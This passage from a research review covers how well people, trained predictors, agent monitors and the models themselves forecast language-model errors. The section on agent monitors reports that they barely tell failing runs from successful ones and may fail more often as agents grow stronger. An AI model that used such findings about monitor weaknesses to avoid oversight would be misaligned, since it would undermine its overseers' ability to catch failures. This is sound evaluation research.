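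Developers can train a model to decline to answer more often, so the ratio of wrong to avoidant answers may have changed since 2023, when the newest of these models came out. People's ability to spot a plausible wrong answer has probably changed less.

### Does it help to see how the model reasoned?

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which might help readers find mistakes even when the answer alone looks plausible. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but could not usually solve the problems.

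Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group of 25 people saw only the answer, and four other groups of 25 also saw some form of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
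| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The last column measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. It corresponds to an AUC of 0.53 when they saw only the answer and 0.58 to 0.60, depending on the explanation, when they also saw one. These figures are close to those for people who read GPT-3.5's explanations, even though this model is newer and its reasoning is much longer.

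In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people a model's full reasoning instead of the answer alone raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as arguments for and against the answer did. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers too, but only by 4 points. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right from wrong, though that description fits the one-sided argument better than the reasoning.

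The experiment is too small to rank the explanations. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two entries in the last column has a standard error of about 10 points. But participants accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, whatever they were shown.

Participants' knowledge of the particular problem seemed to matter more. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out, or could not solve the problem. Among those who saw only the model's answer, people who said they knew the solution correctly judged whether the answer was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for each of the other two groups. They also had to write down their own answer first, so they could compare it with the model's. This fits the calculation for the multiple-choice readers, in which the ability to tell right answers from wrong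 ones came entirely from knowing the answer.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the model's reasoning helpful. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful for understanding how the model got its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged correctly 67% of the time. Bad reasoning may well accompany wrong answers more often than right ones, in which case the participants who found it unhelpful had noticed a real sign of error.

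### Mistakes in school mathematics

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used problems that most adults could solve, so the difficulty of the subject is less likely to explain any errors people missed. Eighty people checked answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a model Meta released in late 2024, to word problems from GSM8K, the set of school-level problems that Lugoloobi and Russell also used. Each person saw two right answers and two wrong ones. One group read the model's ordinary step-by-step solution, and the other read a version divided into labelled steps that each made sense on their own.

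People who read the ordinary solutions judged 68% of the answers correctly, and those who read the structured ones judged 62% correctly. The difference could easily be due to chance, but readers rated the structured version as easier to use and more useful. It was also about three times as long, so people may again have wrongly assumed that a fuller explanation would help them catch errors.

Most failures occurred because people did not notice that anything was wrong. Of the 80 participants, 43 accepted both wrong answers, on problems they could have worked out with pencil and paper. Schröppel could therefore measure how well people corrected mistakes only among the rest, who had caught at least one.

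The wrong answers may have been unusually hard to spot, because Llama 3.3 solves about 95% of the whole set and the experiment drew half of its items from the few problems it fails. Some of those apparent failures could also be errors in the answer key, in which case a participant who accepted the model's answer was right. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that people who know enough to catch mistakes will catch most of them. Checking also takes effort, and people have little reason to make that effort when a solution reads well.

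### When checking is worth the trouble

Users can also test an answer by asking follow-up questions. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people could question a language model about its guess before choosing between two answers. Some got the model to contradict itself, which generally lowered their confidence in the guess. But the study found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone. An exploratory analysis did find that people who had seen arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong.

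Making people more suspicious also leads them to reject more right answers. Readers of DeepSeek R1's answers accepted fewer wrong ones when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw the full reasoning, but they also accepted fewer right ones. This matters more when the model is more accurate, and in all the studies here the researchers included a far larger share of wrong answers than a user of a good model would see.

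Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and people accept 75% of its right answers and 54% of its wrong ones, as the participants who saw R1's full reasoning did. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject about 238 of the 950 right ones and 23 of the 50 wrong ones, or about ten right answers for every wrong one. This would lower the error rate among the answers they accepted from 5% to 3.7%. People would probably trust such a model more as they got used to it, and would then reject fewer right answers but also fewer wrong ones.

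## How well do separately trained predictors do?

People who can't check every answer need to know in advance which items a model is likely to fail. An assessor can predict this for thousands of items.

To build one, someone first runs the model on a large set of items with known answers and records a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure. A program then describes every item in numbers. Some may be features that a person could name, such as the number of digits in a sum. More often they form an embedding, a long list of numbers that another model computes from the text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A classifier then turns an item's numbers into a probability. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the formula is:

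chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is one of the item's numbers. A computer searches for the b and weights w that best fit the recorded results, usually by minimizing log loss. Other classifiers use branching rules instead of a weighted sum.

The builder then tests the forecasts on items left out of training, because a flexible classifier can fit its training items almost perfectly by memorizing them. Even an assessor that does well on new items from the test it trained on may do badly on items from other tests.

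Most assessors make predictions about only one model and need a new record for each new model. Others, such as Generalized Correctness Models, learn from the records of many models.

*Reject before you run* (2022), by Lexin Zhou and others, was an early trial with language models. Small language models predicted where much larger ones would fail at data wrangling, which means putting data from text, forms and spreadsheets into a standard format. A user could then skip those items and save the cost of running the large model on them. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the result as almost halving both errors and computing costs. But catching half the failures doesn't normally halve the cost. If the large model fails 30% of the items and the small model catches half of those failures, the user skips 15% of the runs, plus any items that the small model wrongly rejects.

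### Predicting results on a single exam

Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard for comparing assessors on the same records. It holds the results of 41 models on 11,383 MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers turned each question into numbers in four ways, ranging from counts of short word sequences to OpenAI embeddings. For each model, they trained three classifiers on each version of the questions: two forms of logistic regression and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. This gave 492 model-assessor pairs.

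They plot each pair as an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the model's accuracy on the remaining items as the assessor withholds more of them. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the curve stays flat at 75% if the assessor ranks items at random, and climbs to 100% by the time a perfect assessor has withheld a quarter of the items.

The area under the curve combines all thresholds in one number. For this model it is 0.75 with the random assessor and 0.97 with the perfect one. But a model that is right 97% of the time also scores 0.97 with a random assessor, so the area is a poor measure of how well the assessor predicts, though a reasonable measure of how useful the model and assessor are together.

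Most of the 492 assessors predicted about as well as guessing, some slightly better and some slightly worse. A few reached an AUC near 0.7 and a Winkler's score near 0.15, where 0 is the score for always predicting the base rate. No embedding was consistently best. The best pairs kept a good share of the questions when users could tolerate 20% errors, but that share fell sharply at 10% and was near zero below 5%.

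Part of the reason is that many of the models were weak and the questions were multiple-choice, often with ten options. A model that doesn't know an answer still gets some questions right by luck, and no assessor can foresee which. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, so that a further share g is right by luck. An assessor that knows exactly which answers the model knows would have an AUC of

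AUC = (k + g/2) / (k + g)

If a model knows 5% of the answers and guesses among ten options on the rest, it is right 14.5% of the time, and its assessor can't be expected to exceed an AUROC of 0.67. Consistent with this, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that for the least accurate models, assessors with richer embeddings had worse Winkler's scores than those with cruder ones, which suggests that the assessors with richer embeddings were fitting noise.

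Guessing doesn't explain the results for strong models. The most accurate one, a version of GPT-4o, was right about 75% of the time, and by the same formula the upper limit on its assessor's AUC would be 0.98. An AUC near 0.7 is far below that limit.

GPT-4o's best assessor seems to have learned a fairly crude rule based on question length and subject. Of the questions GPT-4o got wrong, the ones the assessor had rated most likely to be answered correctly were short and came from several subjects, and many of them looked straightforward. The correct answers it had rated least likely were to very long questions, often in law or engineering. Length and subject help predict difficulty, but they don't help much in choosing between two short questions on the same subject.

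To test the assessors on unfamiliar material, the researchers trained them on MMLU-Pro and applied them to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, which Vafa and colleagues also used. Forecasts were worse, especially in calibration, and users could rely on a smaller share of items at each error limit. That share also depends on which models were included, and PredictaBoard has no BIG-Bench Hard results for any version of GPT-4o, so the leading pairs on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. The decline in calibration is better evidence that the assessors had learned facts specific to MMLU-Pro.

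### Rating what each question demands

An embedding mainly captures what a text is about. To predict success on a different exam, it would be better to have a description of what makes an item hard, on scales that mean the same thing on every exam. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built such a description in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The method is called ADeLe, short for AI Evaluation with Demand Levels, according to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary for general readers.

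ADeLe rates each item on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental operations, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and recognizing what one doesn't know. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or on the internet, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to complete it. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, so a four-option question gets 75%.

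In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues relate the levels to human success rates. At level 1, a random group of ten people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who succeeds. Reaching the same chance takes a hundred people at level 2 and a thousand at level 3. This implies that about 26% of people would succeed at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3. The scales are therefore a form of human difficulty rating, with a separate rating for each kind of demand.

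Those percentages are based on GPT-4o's ratings of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, not on direct measurements of each item. GPT-4o applied written rubrics, each with examples for every level. On a sample that five people also rated and discussed until they agreed, its agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

One of the items is a question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o gave it a 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, and a 4 for natural sciences. It gave a 3 each for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality, and a 2 for quantitative reasoning. It gave a 0 each for everyday knowledge, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds.

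Zhou and colleagues derive an ability profile from a model's results on the rated items to see whether the model can meet these demands. For each scale, they plot the model's success rate at every level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. For each curve, the researchers use only items on which no other demand is higher than the one being plotted, so that other demands don't distort the curve. The question about the 58-year-old man therefore counts towards the applied-science curve, at level 5, but not towards the natural-science curve.

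Comparing a question's demands with a model's abilities gives a rough forecast. Llama 3.1 405B succeeds slightly more than half the time when the natural-science demand is level 4, and less than 40% of the time at level 5. If its ability in applied sciences is similar, it will probably get the question wrong because it lacks medical knowledge, not because its arithmetic is poor.

The researchers make their main forecasts without the ability profile. They train a separate assessor for each model that takes only the 19 ratings as input. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. One tree might check whether the applied-science demand is above 4 and then whether the question is multiple-choice. The ability profile helps a person understand why a forecast is low, but the accuracy figures below are for the random forest.

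### Familiar tasks and new ones

The 16,108 items cover 63 tasks. The 15 evaluated models were released up to early 2025 and range from OpenAI's small Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two that read the text of the question. One was a random forest that used GloVe, an older kind of embedding that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and averaged these lists over the question. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that they trained further to predict success.

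| Average AUC over 15 models | Demand ratings | GloVe embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model discriminated as well as the demand ratings. It took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop for the random forest. That comparison leaves out the computation needed for the ratings. GPT-4o has to apply all the rubrics to every new item before the assessor can make a forecast, which could easily take more computation than running a small model and seeing what it answers.

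The assessor based on demand ratings was much better calibrated on familiar tasks. The average gap between forecast and actual success was 1.1 percentage points, against 4.3 for the fine-tuned assessor. In the supplement's counts for GPT-4o, the fine-tuned assessor gave 8,040 items a forecast above 90% and the demand-based one only 5,615, although the two had nearly the same AUC. The fine-tuned assessor's forecasts were too extreme, and a builder could probably correct most of that by moving them towards the base rate. The difference in calibration is therefore weak evidence about which description of the items is better.

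New material is a better test of that. When Zhou and colleagues withheld whole benchmarks from training, the AUC of the demand-based assessor fell to 0.75 and its calibration error rose to 4 points. They report that the performance of the other two assessors dropped drastically. The demand-based assessor's AUC fell most for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. The demand ratings seem to capture something that carries over between benchmarks, but forecasts for a new kind of task are likely to be clearly worse than the headline figure suggests.

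The calibration counts also show how useful the forecasts are on familiar tasks. The demand-based assessor gave o1 a more than 80% chance of success on 12,249 items, or 76% of the total. If items in each ten-point band succeeded at the rate of its midpoint, o1 would get about 8% of these wrong, compared with 16% of all the items. For GPT-4o, 57% of the items were above the 80% threshold, and it would get about 9% of them wrong, compared with 29% of all the items. A user who accepts a 10% error rate could therefore delegate more than half of the items to either model. On PredictaBoard, the share of items a user could delegate fell sharply at this limit.

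In the supplementary analysis, six of the 19 ratings were enough to keep the AUC within 0.01 to 0.03 of the full set's on average. The most informative rating was how much an item requires recognizing what one knows and doesn't know. Unguessability came second, so the assessor relied quite heavily on how easy an item was to guess. Unguessability, atypicality and volume alone predicted success fairly well. The researchers treat this as a fault in the benchmarks, which are meant to measure ability rather than luck or length. A forecaster can still use these clues if they also predict success on the tasks that users bring.

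GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUC of 0.88. It was also the most predictable for the two assessors that didn't use ratings. So although GPT-4o produced the ratings, and they could partly reflect its own weaknesses, this is unlikely to be the main reason it was so predictable.

### Why the same kind of assessor scores higher on a mixed test

Even the GloVe assessor averaged 0.805 on ADeLe, while the best assessors on PredictaBoard reached about 0.7, though some of them used far better embeddings. This is probably because ADeLe mixes 63 tasks of very different difficulty, while PredictaBoard uses one exam. On a mixed set, an assessor can score well just by recognizing which task an item belongs to.

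Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 items right on one task and 20 of 100 on another. A forecaster who knows only those two success rates predicts 0.9 for every item in the first task and 0.2 for every item in the second. The 110 right answers and 90 wrong ones form 9,900 right-wrong pairs. The forecast ranks the right answer higher in 7,200 of them and ties in 2,500. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.85. Within either task the AUC is 0.5, because every item gets the same prediction.

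Zhou and colleagues compare their assessors with a forecaster who knows only the model's overall accuracy and so gets an AUC of 0.5. A forecaster who knew the model's average accuracy on each task would be harder to beat. The results on new tasks partly address this, because an assessor can't have learned the average for a task that wasn't in its training data. But it could still predict from the ratings that a whole task is hard, and get a high AUC without distinguishing the items the model gets right from those it gets wrong within that task.

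An AUC for the mixed set overstates how well an assessor can predict errors for a user who has only one kind of work. Someone with a thousand contracts to summarize needs to know which ones the model will get wrong, but an assessor can raise its AUC on the mixed set just by recognizing that contracts are harder than trivia, which doesn't help this user.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Similar confusion affects programs that monitor AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. A monitor reads the steps so far and predicts whether the run will fail, so that someone can stop it early. Researchers have reported AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94 for these monitors. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this performance comes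 from knowing which tasks are hard.

One agent attempted two programming tasks from Django, a widely used web framework, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. A forecaster who knows these rates but sees nothing of the runs gets an AUC of 0.90, despite being unable to tell which attempts at either task will fail. The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easier task and the failure from the harder one, so the forecast ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and tie, which counts as half correct. The forecast ranks the last pair the wrong way round.

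In general, the pooled AUC is a weighted average:

pooled AUC = w × (AUC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUC across tasks)

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model. It is 18% with two tasks but shrinks quickly as tasks are added, and was about 0.07% in a set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each. In that set, if a monitor went from guessing to ranking runs perfectly within every task, and its ranking across tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUC would rise by only 0.0003.

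The table shows results from 80,036 attempts at coding tasks by three Llama 3 models.

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUC | AUC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the same model's other attempts at the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Description of the task and the name of its code repository | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | 0.746 | 0.653 |

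The predictor with the best pooled score uses no information from the run. Reading the first five turns barely helps to identify which attempts will fail. The signal gets stronger in later turns, and not only because short runs have dropped out. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

Monitors built by other researchers did no better early in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one and matched its published pooled score (0.806 against 0.799), but its AUC within tasks was 0.507 after one turn. Probes that read a model's activations during the run also averaged only about 0.51.

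In another set of runs, failures were easiest to recognize for the weakest of 17 models, with an AUC of 0.83 within tasks, while the AUCs for the two strongest were 0.44 and 0.49. There were only 1,000 pairs of a success and a failure at the same task across all 17 models, about 60 per model, so the AUC for any one model is very uncertain. But the overall trend was statistically significant, and it suggests that monitoring gets harder as agents improve.

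These findings count against monitors more than against assessors. An assessor makes its forecast before the run starts, so it gives the same forecast for every attempt at a task. Its AUC within a task is therefore 0.5 by definition, but users want it to tell them which tasks are hard.

That knowledge can greatly increase the number of tasks a model solves on a fixed budget. The researchers replayed recorded runs of Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on 500 coding tasks with a budget of two million tokens (the word fragments by which developers measure usage). Qwen solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn. It solved about 167 when it started with those that another model had solved most often relative to the tokens needed, and 173 when the order was based on perfect knowledge of its own success rates. The replay assumed that the average token use for each task was already known, which would not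 be true for new work. Even so, one model's success rates were a very good guide to the other's, with a correlation of 0.86 across the 500 tasks.

Stopping runs early was much less useful. In a replay with the other model, adding a monitor to this kind of task selection did not increase the number of tasks solved at any budget. The researchers estimate that a monitor would need a within-task AUC of 0.84 to 0.93 to help, but early monitors reach 0.50 to 0.55.

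### How much of the error is chance?

A forecaster who sees only the item will make some mistakes if the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails it. Zhou and colleagues attribute some uncertainty, which they regard as irreducible, to lucky guesses, items a model has memorized, random variation between runs, and changes in wording that alter the answer. They also cite errors in grading and in GPT-4o's ratings, and conclude that their results understate what assessors can do.

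Some of these are gaps in the assessor's information rather than chance. Whether a model has memorized an item is fixed, so a better-informed forecaster could know it. An assessor that reads the text could also learn that the model handles one wording of a question better than another, even if both get identical ratings. Only variation between runs of exactly the same item limits every forecaster, and the supplement doesn't measure it.

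In the agent data, repeated attempts produced at least one success and one failure in between 22% and 41% of model-task pairs. This share depends on the number of attempts. If a model's chance of succeeding at a task is q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. With a 90% chance of success, both outcomes appear 27% of the time in three attempts and 65% of the time in ten. A few attempts can therefore make a model look more consistent than it is.

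The 17 models failed in 58% of runs, so predicting that rate every time gives a Brier score of 0.243. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the variation in outcomes was between combinations of model and task, and the other 30% was between runs of the same combination. Forecasts made before a run therefore can't be expected to achieve a Brier score below roughly 0.073.

The paper's own results fit this estimate. Each model attempted each task about three times. A forecaster that has only two earlier attempts to go on should expect a score about 1.5 times the floor, or 0.11, and the predictor that used only the model's other attempts at the same task scored 0.103. A predictor that used only the record of the current run scored 0.211.

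In 67,074 coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, the failure rate in other attempts at the same task predicted whether a run would fail with an AUC of 0.974, so chance lowered the best possible AUC only slightly. A predictor that had only the task description and the repository name reached 0.616, and a more elaborate system reached at most 0.72 before the agent started work. Nearly all of the gap between these scores and 0.974 comes from not knowing how hard each task is for the model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an assessor that did better on SWE-bench Verified, reaching 0.786 from the problem statement alone and 0.841 with further information about the task.

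The limit may be lower for agents that deal with customers. On tau2-bench, a test in areas such as retail and telecoms, agents attempted each task four times. Predicting each attempt from the failure rate in the other three gave a median AUC of 0.855. Including the predicted attempt in the failure rate raised this to 0.954, which is too high because the forecast then uses part of the answer. The true limit probably lies between the two, but four attempts per task are too few to show where.

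## How well do models predict their own success?

A user can ask a model to estimate its own chance of success on any question, even if the model has just been released. Unlike an assessor, this self-prediction doesn't require anyone to collect and mark the model's past answers first.

Researchers get self-predictions in three ways. They ask the model for a probability before it attempts an item, ask for one after it has answered, or use numbers computed inside the model instead of what it writes. For the third method, some researchers show the model a question and the answer it gave, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability it assigns to the word "yes". Others train a probe on the model's activations, but a probe has to learn from past results, so it is partly an assessor.

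In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The models also showed encouraging results when estimating whether their own proposed answers were true. The researchers also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. This worked well on familiar tasks, but the predictions were poorly calibrated on new ones.

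### Asking before the attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. On average, every model's estimates were higher than its actual success rate. Most models' estimates still distinguished the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance (AUC above 0.5).

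Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve too. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, although several of them discriminated better than most of the Claude models.

The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning in the models that use it, because such a model could otherwise solve the task before giving an estimate that was meant to come first. The results may therefore understate what these models can do in normal use.

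In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues made overconfidence costly. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. If it accepted, it gained $1 for success and lost $1 for failure, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and ran 512 such sequences. The expected profit per offer, in dollars, is

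profit = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every offer earns nothing on average, and one that predicts its success perfectly earns 50 cents per offer. A model that accepts 60% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 10 cents per offer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly every contract at first but only about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose even though its AUC did not. It had some ability from the start to distinguish tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail, but this added little profit until it became more selective. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate and made almost no profit. Every model's average forecast of its own success stayed above 50%, despite repeated failures. The models' decisions were roughly rational and somewhat cautious given those forecasts, so their losses came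 mainly from inaccurate forecasts.

### Asking during and after the work

A model gains information as it works on a task, so its forecasts of success should improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this with ten models on 499 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each time a model used a tool, such as by running a test, it then estimated its chance of eventually solving the issue.

All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' AUC rose early in the run and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on the issues they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the issues they failed to solve. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling solved from unsolved issues as they worked, but only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at this after finishing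 than after their first step. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

These AUCs compare runs on different issues, so they don't measure whether a model can tell that a particular run is going wrong. But they show that a model doesn't reliably become more realistic after seeing its own work. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies of simpler questions in which many models were also more overconfident after answering than before.

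### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Asking models about their "confidence" may be the problem. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, from chess problems to moral judgements, and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven scales. The scales were confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. They treated a high effort rating as a prediction of failure.

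For most models, ratings of effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On average, each model's best scale beat confidence by 7 to 10 AUC points, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Picking the best of seven scales on the same data would produce some gain by chance, but this should be only about a point, because there were about 3,200 questions at each of two difficulty levels. The more emotional scales, such as pleasantness, added little.

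Effort was also the best-calibrated scale, but this finding is weaker. The researchers had to rescale effort ratings into probabilities. Also, ratings that stay near the average can look well calibrated even if they carry little information, which is how Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain the low calibration error of pleasantness. This can't explain all of effort's advantage, because effort also had the best discrimination.

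Those ratings came after the answer. On the harder tasks, the researchers also tried the scales before the answer, and a model could reflect on one or more scales and then decline to answer. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right among those it chose to answer.

| Condition | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer everything | 28.2 | 38.2 | 52.4 |
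| May decline, no reflection | 32.2 | 44.4 | 52.5 |
| Reflects on confidence | 35.2 | 45.7 | 52.8 |
| Reflects on effort | 39.4 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Reflects on confidence, effort and ability | 41.5 | 53.4 | 53.2 |

Reflecting on effort helped Claude most, but about six in ten of the answers it chose to give were still wrong. Gemini rarely declined questions it would have gotten wrong, even though its ratings were informative, so it seems to have made little use of them in deciding whether to answer.

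DeepSeek's 53.4% can't come from declining questions alone. The paper also scores how well each model chose which questions to decline. Based on DeepSeek's score, it would have declined about 19 questions in 100 and answered 47% of the rest correctly if every refusal had been justified. Reflecting on all three scales therefore probably improved its answers too, which is useful but different from predicting its own success.

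The effort scale worked best on tasks that required reasoning, while the confidence and ability scales worked better on tasks that mainly required recall. This may be because a model can fail to recall a fact without any sign of effort. Failures of recall were also easier to predict.

### Rating its skill at a whole task

A user with thousands of similar cases may only want to know whether a model is suited to the job. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) studies jobs in which a model reads facts about a person or thing and estimates the chance of some outcome, such as a bank's customer signing up for a savings deposit. The paper measures success by AUC, a score for how well the model ranks the cases.

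Four models received descriptions of 31 datasets and predicted how well they would do on each, giving either an AUC or a rating of their skill. GPT-4o's predictions had some relation to its actual performance, but those of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had none.

The spread of a model's estimates was a better guide to its performance on a dataset for all four models. If a model gives nearly every customer the same chance of signing up, it has probably found little in the data to tell them apart. The standard deviation of the estimates explained 60.5% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance between datasets and 27% of the variation in Llama's. Measuring the spread doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it does require running the model on many cases first.

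Ren and colleagues then created 285 more jobs by having the models predict other columns of the same tables. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.72 over all 316 jobs, but 0.84 on those where its estimates had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. Only 19% of the variation in its performance was between datasets, so success on one column was a poor guide to success on another column of the same table. A broad claim such as "good with medical data" would therefore have helped little, whether the model or a person made it.

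### Reading the forecast from inside the model

A model's internal activations may predict whether it will answer correctly better than its stated confidence does. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes on activations outperformed stated confidence in all three domains tested. Probes applied to activations after the model had worked out its answer were also better calibrated than probes applied beforehand.

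*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a forecasting model was right 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 93%, and only 44% of the time when it stated 75%. The model's calibration error was 9.3 points, compared with 4.4 for a probe.

The probe has an advantage when calibration is compared, because it learns from answers marked right or wrong. Those answers could also be used to correct the stated probabilities, so it is fairer to compare the two methods on discrimination, which is how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

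A probe can also score well just by recognizing hard questions, as assessors do. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) checked for this in models that run the same layers several times. Activations from early in the reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right, but across questions they added little to a baseline that included each question's difficulty. They could still help separate right from wrong attempts at the same question.

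### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behavior, an ability philosophers call privileged access. If language models have something like it, a model should predict its own success better than an equally capable outsider with the same evidence.

Most studies of whether models predict themselves better than other models do have tested behaviour other than success, and their results conflict. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict properties of their own outputs did so better than other models could. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its choices helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, including stronger models. However, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026)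 describes a case in which a model correctly reported its own temperature setting, but a different model could infer it just as well from the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses critics' objection that any model predicts similar models best and is most similar to itself.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained models on MMLU questions to predict whether their own answers, or those of another model, would be correct. The predictor received only the question in one setting, and both the question and the answer in the other.

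Their main comparison uses the share of correct yes-or-no predictions. When the predictor saw only the question, Llama 3 70B predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's success correctly 78.2% of the time. AUC is more informative, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right and always predicting "correct" would therefore do about as well as either model.

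Comparing two predictors on only one target model is also an unfair test of self-knowledge, since one may be the better predictor overall. Averaging over both models in a pair corrects for this, because each model is then predictor once and target once in both the self-prediction average and the cross-prediction average. The averages below come from the AUCs that Xiao and colleagues report.

| Pair of models | What the predictor sees | AUC, predicting itself | AUC, predicting the other |
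|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B | Question | 0.755 | 0.743 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question | 0.729 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B | Question | 0.738 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B | Question and answer | 0.813 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question and answer | 0.783 | 0.797 |

When the predictor saw only the question, models predicted themselves better by about one point of AUC or less. Each AUC has a standard error of about one point, so this could be chance, although the difference was in the same direction for all three pairs. When the predictor also saw the answer, models did slightly worse on themselves. If that difference is real, it is unsurprising, because a model that has made a mistake is likely to repeat it when checking the answer. In a further test, which involved no training, five models averaged an AUC of 0.685 when predicting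 themselves and 0.694 when predicting other models.

### Learning from the records of many models

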